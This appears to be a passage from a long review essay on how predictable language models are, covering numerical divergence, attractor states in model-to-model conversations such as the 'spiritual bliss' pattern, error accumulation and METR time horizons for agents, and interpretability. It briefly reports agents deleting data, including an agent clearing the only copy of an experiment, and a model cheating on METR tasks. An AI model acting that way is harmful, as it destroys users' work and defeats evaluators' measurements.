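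This suggests that different chains of thought usually lead to the same answer if they have enough steps to finish. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the problems on which chains finish early are probably the easy ones. When Jones raised the thinking limit for one model from 1,536 to 4,096 steps, 17% of its sampled answers still changed. It is therefore unknown how often chains agree on hard problems when they have ample steps to finish.

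He also checked whether chaos is associated with mistakes. On 4,000 multiplication problems, a model was 7.1 percentage points less accurate on prompts that made its continuous loop chaotic. The difference disappeared once he controlled for problem difficulty.

How much the scores reported by Yuan and colleagues vary also depends on the test. Although over 90% of the texts on the 500 mathematics problems diverged in BF16, the reasoning model's total score had a standard deviation of only about 1 percentage point across the 12 set-ups. On AIME'24, a set of 30 harder competition problems, the standard deviation was 9 points, or nearly three problems. Scores on small tests vary more, so difficulty may not be the only reason. A total can also stay steady while some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, as Du and colleagues' comparison of number formats showed.

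Agents take actions over many steps, so a different word has more chances to lead to a different outcome. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that, at temperature zero, one coding agent's runs typically diverged after 56 tokens and another's after 32. In one example, a slight difference in reasoning at token 94 led to opposite outcomes, which shows that this can happen but not that it is common.

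A forecaster can therefore still predict a model's answer when the wording diverges, provided that most continuations lead to the same answer. This seems to be true of easy arithmetic. It is not true of a decision that the model is almost equally likely to make either way, so a forecaster would do better to give a probability for it.

### Measurements that are missing

The experiments that compared answers used models with at most 32 billion weights, and Yuan and colleagues tested none above eight billion. The Feynman experiment used a much larger model but compared only texts. Someone should run a large current model twice on each of several thousand tasks, changing only the batch size, and record whether the two runs reach the same answer, make the same decision to refuse or comply, and take the same important actions. Some of the tasks should be hard, and the runs should be long enough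 to finish. If texts usually diverged but decisions agreed in nearly every pair, numerical sensitivity would be a minor obstacle to coarse prediction. If decisions often differed, even a forecaster who had the weights would need to know the server's exact arithmetic to predict more than probabilities.

A second experiment could test whether errors grow exponentially before the first token changes. Researchers would disturb the same prompts by amounts ranging over many powers of ten, in high-precision arithmetic, and count the tokens before the texts first differ. If errors grow exponentially, each tenfold reduction in the disturbance should add about the same number of tokens to the count. If near-ties are the cause, each reduction should multiply the typical count by about ten.

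## Whether long conversations between models settle into patterns

If conversations between language models have attractors, as the rule 2.5x(1 − x) does, their long-run behaviour can be predicted roughly even when their exact wording can't. To show that such attractors exist, researchers need conversations that start very differently but end alike, and that return to the same ending after being disturbed.

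### Rewriting that alternates between two versions

The simplest case is a model that keeps rewriting its own output. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had several models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences over 15 rounds, with each round starting from the previous round's result. In each round they generated ten candidates and kept the most probable. One sentence, about a delaying tactic in the US Senate, ended up alternating between two versions, one calling the tactic "a safeguard" and the other "a protection".

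They measured this with edit distance, the share of characters that someone would have to change to turn one text into another. If Tᵢ is the text after round i and d is the edit distance, their score is

τ = 1 − average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂),

so it equals 1 when every text matches the one from two rounds earlier. Llama-3-70B scored 0.60 and GPT-4o-mini 0.83. An ordinary paraphrase has an edit distance of about 0.68 from its source, which corresponds to a score of only 0.32. A text that had simply stopped changing would also score 1, but comparisons of every pair of rounds showed two groups, one of odd rounds and one of even rounds.

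The likely reason is that a sentence is a paraphrase of its own paraphrase. Once the model gives both versions a high probability, each becomes the obvious rewrite of the other. This suggests that a model also told to avoid the previous version should fall into a three-step cycle, and it did. Translating a text back and forth between two languages also produced two-step cycles.

The pattern persisted when Wang and colleagues chose one of four prompts at random in each round, and when they alternated between four models. Replacing words with synonyms in 5% of the text lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, although swapping words around lowered it to 0.62. This is good evidence of a true attractor, because the texts largely return to the cycle after a disturbance. But keeping the most probable of ten candidates removes much of the randomness, and the cycles were weaker when the researchers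 picked a candidate at random. Once the cycle has begun, a forecaster can predict round 15 well from round 13, but can't tell from the original sentence which two versions the text will alternate between.

### Debates between copies of one model

Conversations are less constrained than paraphrases. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, such as zoos, the death penalty and free college tuition. One debater supported a proposal and the other opposed it. The debaters were copies of the same model in self-play and different models in mixed play.

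A separate program converted each message into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that is similar for messages with similar meanings. Ko and Geiping subtracted the average embedding for each topic to compare a debate about zoos with one about tuition. The debates started close together on a plot of the two directions in which the self-play messages varied most, then moved towards a different region for each model.

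To check whether the assigned roles caused this, the researchers called both debaters "discussants" and gave them no side to defend, and the models still separated. When they repeated some of the original debates with three random seeds, the runs ended in similar regions. These results make it unlikely that the roles or a particular seed produced the pattern, though both checks rely on looking at the two-dimensional plot.

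For a numerical test, they used all 384 dimensions and calculated a basin separation score. It takes the average squared distance between a model's final messages and those of the nearest other model, and divides it by the model's own spread, which is the average squared distance of its final messages from their centre. The scores ran from 1.50 to 4.08:

| Model | Separation score | Spread across topics, last turn ÷ first turn |
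|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.08 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.39 | 0.87 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.31 | 1.49 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.05 | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (10 turns only) | 1.84 | 2.59 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.81 | 1.31 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1.55 | 1.48 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 1.50 | 1.51 |

Ko and Geiping treat a score above 1 as evidence that a model's region is separate from its neighbour's. However, the score can never be below 1. If the two models have spreads W₁ and W₂, and D is the distance between their centres, then the score for the first model is

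(W₁ + W₂ + D²) / W₁ = 1 + (W₂ + D²) / W₁.

Two models with the same centre and the same spread would score 2, and four of the eight models score less than that. Only about 1.09 of the highest score, Gemini 2.5 Flash's 4.08, comes from the gap between its centre and that of its neighbour, GPT-4o mini. About 1.99 comes from GPT-4o mini's wide spread, and the remaining 1 is automatic.

The regions may still be separate, because widely spread groups can be distinct in 384 dimensions. A better test would be to train a simple classifier on the final messages from some topics and measure how often it identifies the model from messages on the other topics. Ko and Geiping did calculate a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when points lie closer to their own group than to any other. On the two-dimensional plot, it was 0.066 when they grouped the endings by model and −0.032 when they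 grouped them by topic. The endings therefore cluster more by model than by topic, but only loosely.

The last column of the table is a more direct check for an attractor, which should make conversations with different starting points more alike. The final messages on different topics were more alike than the first ones for three models and less alike for the other five. All the debates opened with similar messages, so some spreading out is compatible with a broad attractor, but the broader an attractor is, the less it helps with forecasting.

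The safest forecast may be that messages will become more agreeable, whichever models are talking. Ko and Geiping had another language model rate each message for agreement on a scale from −1 to 1, and the average rating rose from 0.28 in the first three turns to 0.69 in the last three. Models did not always change their positions when their language became more agreeable. In questionnaires after each turn, the Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards neutral answers, while Grok 4.1 remained strongly supportive.

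### When one model pulls another

When two different models debated each other, their final messages were on average 23.6% closer together than the same two models' final messages when each debated itself. The figure ranged from −1.3% (slightly further apart) for Grok 4.1 paired with Gemini 2.5 Flash to 68% for GPT-4o mini paired with GPT-4.1 nano.

To see which model had moved, Ko and Geiping drew a line from each model's self-play ending to its partner's. A model's pull is how far it moved along this line, with 0 meaning not at all and 1 meaning the whole way. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average pull, 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano the highest, 0.67. GPT-4.1 nano's figure comes from a single pairing, so it may reflect that one partner. Haiku faced five partners and clearly moved four of them more than they moved it.

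Chance can produce some apparent pull. If a model's self-play debate happened to end farther from the partner than usual, a new debate that ended in the model's usual place would count as a move towards the partner. The ratings are easier to interpret. Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than any other model, and its partners did so more when debating it than in self-play.

### The "spiritual bliss" state

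The best-known ending of this kind came from an experiment with less structure. In May 2025, Anthropic reported connecting two copies of Claude Opus 4, then its newest model, with instructions such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or their own existence. They went on to profuse thanks, and by turn 30 most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or messages of empty space. In 200 such conversations the word "consciousness" appeared 96 times on average, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor. (Ko and Geiping attach the 90% figure to the blissful ending, but it refers to the talk of consciousness.)

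The state also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests that gave the model a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. But when the two copies could end the conversation, they typically did so after about seven turns, before reaching the state. The prediction that they would reach it therefore depended on requiring them to continue.

Anthropic hadn't predicted any of this and described the state as "unexpected". Two of its researchers, Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish, explained their surprise in an interview (*Claude Finds God*). They had seen similar transcripts online from earlier Claude models, but assumed that those took special prompting. Bowman had written prompts to reproduce another genre from the internet, dark prophecies about the end of the world, but got almost none of it, and the blissful conversations kept appearing instead. Outsiders had observed the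 behaviour before Anthropic did, but neither the report nor the interview mentions anyone who forecast that Claude Opus 4 would show it.

After the pattern was observed, the writer Scott Alexander suggested in *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025) that Claude has a slight bias towards such topics, and that this bias grows as each copy builds on the other's messages. If every message strengthened a tendency by 10%, 30 messages would multiply it by about 17. Bowman thought this explanation roughly right, but it doesn't explain which bias becomes dominant. Fish wasn't surprised that two copies would go to some extreme, but said of this one, "I would not have guessed that." The interviewers pointed out that simple amplification should make the conversations ever more manic, whereas they ended in calm and silence. Fish agreed that extrapolating from an early stage would have predicted the wrong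 ending.

### Endings change with the model

In April 2026, Anthropic ran 200 self-conversations of 30 turns with each of several models. The blissful ending appeared in 32% of conversations with Claude Opus 4.1 and in none with any model from the 4.5 generation onwards. A forecaster in 2025 might reasonably have expected the later Claude models to end in bliss too. Instead, 57% of conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 ended in exchanges of single emoji, and 55% of those with Claude Mythos Preview ended in a coherent but circular discussion of why the conversation couldn't end.

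Other companies' models have their own habits, according to the 2026 online survey *models have some pretty funny attractor states*. Two copies of GPT-5.2 tended to design systems and procedures. Asked to talk about climbing, they finished by repeating "Grades are local". When a prompt forbade frameworks, code and structured plans, they still produced a scheme for choosing between options by turn 22. The survey found no single characteristic ending for OLMo, an open model, but its tests of partly trained versions showed that further training can change how conversations end. At one stage every conversation became a word-for-word loop, while later versions mostly ended in short meditative phrases.

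These results come from only five openings per model. One commenter complained that all five, such as "Explore freely", sounded vaguely hippie-ish and might have encouraged the spiritual tone. Another doubted that Claude's claim to be secretly human was an attractor, and the survey's author replied that it had happened only once.

One trait did carry over between experiments. In Anthropic's free conversations, Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only model that mostly discussed the conversation itself, which it did in 50% of cases. Two months later, Ko and Geiping reported the same habit in their debates, which used different instructions and scoring. Someone who had read Anthropic's report could have predicted that result. This is probably the best evidence that the patterns depend on the models as well as the set-ups.

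### Drift and irregularity

Long conversations can also change a model's character without bringing it to any fixed ending, which researchers call persona drift. Ko and Geiping cite a 2024 experiment in which Llama-2-70B moved significantly away from its assigned character within eight rounds of talking to itself. They also cite Lu and colleagues' *The assistant axis* (2026), which identifies a direction in models' internal activity, the "Assistant Axis", along which models drift during long conversations. The drift is greatest when the conversation turns to the model's own nature or when the user is emotionally vulnerable. Conversations between two copies of a model often turn to their own nature, so the same drift may contribute to their strange endings. Measuring a model's position on the axis could show that it is leaving its usual character, but knowing the direction of drift isn't enough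 to predict where the model will end up.

Larger groups of models may not settle at all. According to Ko and Geiping, *Chaotic dynamics in multi-LLM deliberation* (Shimao and colleagues, 2026) describes chaotic regimes in networks of models that exchange opinions. Statistical forecasts might still work, as they do for the chaotic rule 4x(1 − x). A forecaster might then predict how often a group holds each opinion, but not which opinion it will hold after a given number of rounds.

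### How far "attractor" is a metaphor

In mathematics, an attractor is defined by how a system behaves as the number of steps grows without limit. The conversation experiments stop after 20 to 50 turns, so a pattern at turn 30 might be a stage on the way to something else, as the talk of consciousness was for Claude Opus 4. Researchers also use the word in other senses. *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (Chytas and Singh, 2026) applies it to the layers inside a single pass through the model, where prompts about the same subject, such as *The Lord of the Rings*, end up with similar internal states. That result has no direct bearing on how a conversation ends.

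Some of the structure can also come from how it is measured. A two-axis plot shows only part of the variation among 384 numbers, and Ko and Geiping's separation scores were mostly higher on the plot than in the full space. *Mapping LLM attractor states* (2026) reports clusters of conversations, but a commenter objected that the method involves asking the model a particular question, and that the clusters might disappear with a different one.

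The paraphrase cycles come closest to a measured attractor, because they have a defined state and a numerical score, and they mostly survive disturbances. The regions in Ko and Geiping's debates are a measured tendency. Calling them attractors would also imply that they are stable, which Ko and Geiping haven't tested by disturbing the debates. Anthropic's blissful ending was frequent enough to help predict further conversations with the same model under the same conditions. It is less useful for predicting how models behave when they have work to do, because tests, users and the task itself keep introducing new information.

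### Forecasts made before the runs

Nobody has a theory for predicting where long conversations between models will end up that is as specific as the partial one for retraining, in which each generation of a model learns from text written by the last. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) started from a theorem that a long chain of ideal learners converges to the biases they all began with, and derived five predictions from it and from related work on human language. The most distinctive was that one measure of how systematically sentences express meaning would rise and then fall. In the experiments, it peaked at generation 3 and had dropped well below that by generation 10. The theorem doesn't transfer directly to conversations, because they leave the models' weights unchanged.

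In the corresponding test for conversations, forecasters would assign a probability to each ending on a fixed list, such as emoji exchanges, spiritual language, verbatim loops or continued discussion of the topic. They would publish these forecasts before a new model's first self-conversations. Researchers would then run several hundred conversations from varied openings, including dry and technical ones, and have judges who don't know the forecasts sort the endings. Some runs should last hundreds of turns, and in others the researchers should insert an unrelated message near the end to see whether the pattern returns.

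Forecasters would have to beat the simple guess that a new model's conversations will end as its predecessor's did, a guess that failed badly between Claude Opus 4.1 and the 4.5 generation. If people who had studied the weights or the training data did much better than that guess, it would be strong evidence that knowledge of a model helps people predict its long-run behaviour. If only earlier runs of the same model helped, forecasters could still predict how its conversations end, but only after seeing some of them.

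## Whether errors accumulate over long tasks

A long task, unlike an open-ended conversation, has a result that can be right or wrong. If every step carries a small chance of a mistake that ruins the result, a long enough task will almost certainly fail. That would make the outcome easy to forecast, and it would mean that no model that writes one token at a time could reliably complete very long tasks.

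### A small chance, repeated

LeCun made this argument in slides for a seminar at New York University, quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. Let e be the chance that any one token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ.

If e is 0.001 and n is 5,000, this is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. LeCun accepted that training can reduce e but thought nothing could remove the problem while models generate text this way.

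Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and asks whether its assumptions hold for the systems people run. The formula assumes that errors are independent, equally likely at every token, and never corrected. Each assumption greatly affects the result. If e is 0 for half of all prompts and 0.002 for the other half, the average is still 0.001, but the model answers about 50% of prompts correctly at 5,000 tokens instead of 0.7%.

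Now suppose that e is 0.001 everywhere, but that a model which has gone wrong gets back on track with probability r at each token. In the long run, the probability that it is on track is r/(e + r). If r is 0.01, so that a mistake lasts 100 tokens on average, this probability settles at about 91% and does not keep falling as the text gets longer. A commenter on the online essay *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* likewise pointed out that a model that reasons in writing can reach a wrong answer, notice the mistake and revise it.

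On some tasks accuracy declines much as LeCun's argument suggests. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The prompt contained the full method, and the researchers relabelled the disks at random so that models couldn't recite a memorized solution. As the number of moves grew, accuracy fell along the curve expected if small random errors accumulate. In such a task the model gets no feedback when it makes a wrong move, so it has little chance to recover.

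### After the first mistake

Agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks, get more feedback. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science, and had people mark the first mistake in each. After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs. In 38.5%, they never detected the mistake. Agents doing software engineering often missed mistakes in their reasoning but recovered because feedback from the environment exposed them. Agents operating a computer more often noticed that something was wrong but stayed stuck.

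So mistakes are sometimes corrected, contrary to LeCun's third assumption, but they are not independent. A step was about 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the step before it was wrong. Differences between tasks may explain part of this ratio, because a hard task contains many wrong steps even if none of them causes the next. But Rahman and colleagues also found that earlier mistakes caused many of the later ones.

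*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested for this effect with a synthetic task that supplied both the plan and the necessary facts, so the model only had to carry out the steps. Models made more mistakes when the text so far contained their own mistakes. Larger models didn't avoid this, but models that reasoned before each step largely did. The title refers to another consequence of the (1 − e)ⁿ formula, which is that an improvement that looks negligible on a short test can make a model far more useful on long tasks. A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error, while one that gets 99.9% right has an even chance of completing 693.

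*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) gives a different account of how agents fail. It compared repeated runs of the same tasks and found that failing agents drifted gradually from the sequence of tools used in successful runs, rather than failing because of a single early mistake. This account suggests that a forecaster watching a run should look for growing divergence from that sequence, while the other suggests looking for the first wrong step.

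### A half-life for agents

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. In early 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant failure rate per minute of the time a human would need for the task fitted METR's results about as well as the curve METR used. He compared this to radioactive decay, with the 50% horizon as the agent's half-life. Under this model, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task. The model also predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude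 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes, or about 0.25 times the 50% horizon. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents were poor at recovering from failures.

In February 2026 he changed his mind. The analyst Gus Hamilton had fitted a curve with one more parameter, the Weibull curve

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ),

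where S(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t and s sets the scale. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant. If k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. As Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, reports, k was significantly below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, the two curves make very different predictions:

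| | Constant rate (k = 1) | Declining rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Task length for 99% success | 8.7 minutes | 31 seconds |
| Task length for 80% success | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Chance of success at 20 hours | 25% | 35% |

METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concluded that these horizons are deeply uncertain. That uncertainty is a serious problem for anyone who wants to predict whether an agent is reliable enough for unsupervised work.

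### Why the curve doesn't show what happens inside a task

Even a perfectly measured curve of success rate against task length couldn't show that an agent's failure rate declines during a task. Suppose that half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of eight hours. The agent then succeeds on 71% of one-hour tasks and 25% of eight-hour tasks. A single constant failure rate fitted to the first figure would predict only 6% for the second, so the rate seems to fall with length. But the rate is constant within every task, and it seems to fall only because nearly all the eight-hour tasks that the agent completes are of the easier kind. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proved that a mix of constant-rate tasks can produce every curve of the kinds METR and Hamilton fitted in which the rate seems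 to decline throughout.

Repeated runs of the same task give more information about whether the failure rate changes during a task. If each task has its own constant failure rate, and long tasks have the same mix of rates as short ones, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed equals the chance that one run of a two-hour task succeeds. Zhao applied a more general version of this rule to METR's data and found no evidence that failure rates decline during a task. For several of the strongest models, two successes in two runs were more common than the rule predicts, which suggests that the failure rate rises during a task. But this result disappeared in METR's newer data when Zhao used only tasks that people had actually timed.

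It also depends on the assumption that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested the assumption with chains of arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next:

xₖ = aₖxₖ₋₁ + bₖ.

Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, the starting value and the lists of a's and b's for 100 such chains. The model ran each chain eight times at 24 steps and eight times at 48, with the same first 24 steps in both versions. It got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued to 48. The longer lists in the prompt caused most of the difference, although they added only 144 tokens. With a second model and chains of 48 and 96 steps, accuracy on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower in the longer chains.

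These chains are far simpler than METR's tasks, but they show that a model's error rate e can rise on the same steps when the task is longer. A forecaster therefore can't safely predict success on long tasks by measuring e on short ones and raising 1 − e to the number of steps.

When Zhao presented steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct 24th value, the error rate fell back to about what it had been in the short task. Splitting a task can therefore prevent errors from accumulating if someone supplies the correct value at the start of each new part.

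### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) split the Tower of Hanoi puzzle into single moves, the smallest possible steps, and gave each to a separate call to a model so that no call had to deal with a long history. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A model that got each move right with probability 99% would get them all right with probability about 10⁻⁴⁵⁷⁷. The researchers discarded replies with warning signs of an error and collected votes on each move until one candidate led by a set number of votes. The system completed the 20-disk puzzle without a mistake.

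The arithmetic of voting explains how this is possible. Suppose each vote is right with probability p and that all wrong votes go to the same wrong move. The wrong move wins with probability

1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))ᵏ).

For p = 0.99 and k = 3, the chance of an error at each step is about one in a million, which gives only a 34% chance of completing the whole puzzle. Raising k to 4 reduces the chance of an error to about one in 96 million and increases the chance of completing the puzzle to 99%. A few extra votes per step are enough because the chance of an error falls exponentially with k.

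This refutes any version of LeCun's argument that covers whole systems built from language models. It doesn't settle how well a single model does when it writes one long text. The method also has two requirements that many tasks don't meet. First, the task must divide into small steps whose form is known in advance. METR's example of a genuinely long task, debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems, doesn't divide this way. Second, each vote must be more likely to go to the right answer than to any one wrong answer. If p were 0.4 at some step and the other votes all went to one wrong move, that move would win 84% of the time with k = 4, and more votes would make this worse.

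### Horizons in 2026

Time horizons have grown much faster than a fixed error rate would allow. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and Cotra thought the guess was much too low (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR published an update in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Faisal (2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*), models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length is doubling every 3.6 months. In Ord's original model, the failure rate has fallen from about 1.2% per human-minute for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about 0.03%.

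The exact lengths are much less certain than the direction. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, and the rest used estimates. How METR scores cheating can affect the result even more. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success (eWEEK, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

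The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. A trend fitted to the early growth could predict later growth poorly, though so far cautious forecasters have mostly guessed too low.

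The horizons also mainly cover work that a program can check. METR's update included some tasks that require judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

An agent that fails half the time may fail on the same tasks every time, or on different ones in each run. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of models' error is of each kind. They wanted to know whether very capable systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess", with actions that serve no goal. They split the error on each question into two parts:

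error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is the spread of its answers around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error, summed over all questions, that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same errors every time, and 1 if its errors are purely inconsistent.

The definition has a simple meaning for pass-or-fail scores. If a program passes a test in a share q of runs, then bias² is (1 − q)², variance is q(1 − q), and the total error is 1 − q. Over many tests, the error-incoherence is

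Σ q(1 − q) / Σ (1 − q),

which is the chance that a test failed in one run would be passed in another. A high value means that trying again often works.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 answers per question. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge (GPQA and MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and questions about AI safety. For the multiple-choice questions, they calculated the split from the probabilities a model gave to each option. Two other versions of the split led to similar conclusions.

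Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning, or the number of actions, in every setting where the researchers could measure it. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty might explain this. To check, the researchers divided the answers to each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half was clearly more incoherent, although its accuracy was about the same. Length may still be a symptom of incoherence rather than a cause, since a model whose reasoning is already incoherent may write more before it settles on an answer. When the researchers instead gave models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

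In the Qwen3 family, with up to 32 billion weights, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were as inconsistent as those of smaller models or more so, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small transformers to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, as if the networks learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. In a survey, one group of people rated AI models, animals, humans and organizations for intelligence, and another group rated them for coherence. Those rated more intelligent tended to be rated less coherent.

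Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers and left bias unchanged. Voting worked in the million-step puzzle for the same reason. The researchers point out that an agent acting in the world often can't use this remedy, because it can't undo its actions and try again.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI systems will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents and are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their measurements support the first claim better than the second. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while inconsistent errors become rarer. If bias² falls from 10 to 1 and variance from 10 to 3, the share rises from 50% to 75%. The tasks also gave the models little reason to pursue any goal except the right answer. They acknowledge this, and worry that where developers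 have specified the goal badly, the resulting bias would come to dominate as models improve. For open-ended safety questions, they could measure only how much the answers varied in meaning, which doesn't show whether the model's decisions changed. Varied behaviour can also serve a consistent goal, as when AlphaZero plays many different games while always aiming to win.

### What a forecaster can do with each kind

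Someone who understands a consistent error can predict when it will happen next. A forecaster can give only a rate for inconsistent errors, unless they can reproduce the random draws and the arithmetic. But a rate can be enough to predict totals closely. If each of an agent's runs has an independent 50% chance of success, 1,000 runs will nearly always contain between 450 and 550 successes.

In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and varied on the rest. Two runs of the same task would therefore have the same outcome at least five times in six, on average. But each task had only about six runs, and an agent with a 90% chance of success would pass all six more than half the time, so passing every run doesn't show that an agent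 will always succeed.

The same outcome can also have different causes. An agent may fail a task in every run but make a different mistake each time, so we can predict that it will fail but not what damage it will do. Rahman and colleagues found that agents had deleted data even in some runs scored as solved. In one, an agent that had run out of disk space cleared a folder containing the only copy of a long experiment.

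Two studies show how researchers could sort failures by cause. *DeepEdu-F* (2026) describes an agent that failed 142 of 500 tasks. Although the agent was learning from its mistakes as it went, the written diagnoses of 115 of these failures were scored as similar to that of at least one later failure. This only suggests a shared cause, because failures with different causes can have similar descriptions. *ProbeAgent* (2026) uses a stricter test. After a failure, it builds related tasks that differ in their details but allow the same error, and runs the same agent on them. An error that recurs in enough of these tasks counts as a habit of the agent, and one that never recurs counts as specific to the original task.

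To find out how predictable long-run failures are, researchers should run several current agents at least 20 times each on a few hundred tasks that take people a day or more. People would need to mark the first serious mistake in each run, because when Rahman and colleagues tried six leading models as judges, the best one found it in less than a third of runs. Researchers could then compare closely related tasks to distinguish recurring mistakes from one-off ones. They should also give the agents the opening part of each task on its own, to see whether they do it better when nothing follows.

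If most of the serious mistakes recurred, a forecaster could list them in advance and check new tasks for the conditions that trigger them. With mostly one-off mistakes, a forecaster could still predict how often an agent will fail, but not which run will go wrong or what it will damage.

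## What looking inside a model lets researchers predict

A forecaster can estimate an agent's failure rate from its past runs, and perhaps list its habitual mistakes. Someone who has the weights can also look for the causes of a behaviour inside the network. Researchers do this to explain something the model has already done, to predict what it will do on new inputs, or to rule out a behaviour on every input in some set. Explaining is the easiest, because the researcher already knows what the model did and has to account for only one case. An explanation that fits one case may still fail on the next input, and a single overlooked mechanism is enough to invalidate a claim that the model never does something.

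### Tracing one answer

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The model completes one of their prompts, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". The researchers wanted to know whether it first works out that the state is Texas or has memorized the sentence.

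A model's neurons, the units that make up its layers, often respond to several seemingly unrelated things, which makes them hard to label. So the researchers trained a replacement model that approximately reproduces the neurons' effects with 30 million features. A feature is an artificial neuron that is active on few inputs and often corresponds to something a person can name, such as Texas. For a given prompt, the researchers calculate how much each active feature raises or lowers the others and the final output. They call the map of these effects an attribution graph. They then remove unimportant connections and manually group features with related meanings.

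In the graph for the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. Together, these features raise the score for "Austin". The researchers also found a shortcut alongside this two-step route, so the model seems to use both.

The graph describes the replacement model and is only a hypothesis about Claude, so the researchers tested it by changing the activity inside Claude. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital barely changed, and Claude named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Claude completed the sentence with something other than a capital. They also ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features that represented California. When they ran the original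 prompt and substituted these for the Texas features, Claude answered "Sacramento".

The researchers chose their labels and groups before measuring these effects, so they couldn't have fitted them to the results. But some of the agreement is automatic, because the method holds activity at the altered values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that the direct effects in the graph appear before that layer. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

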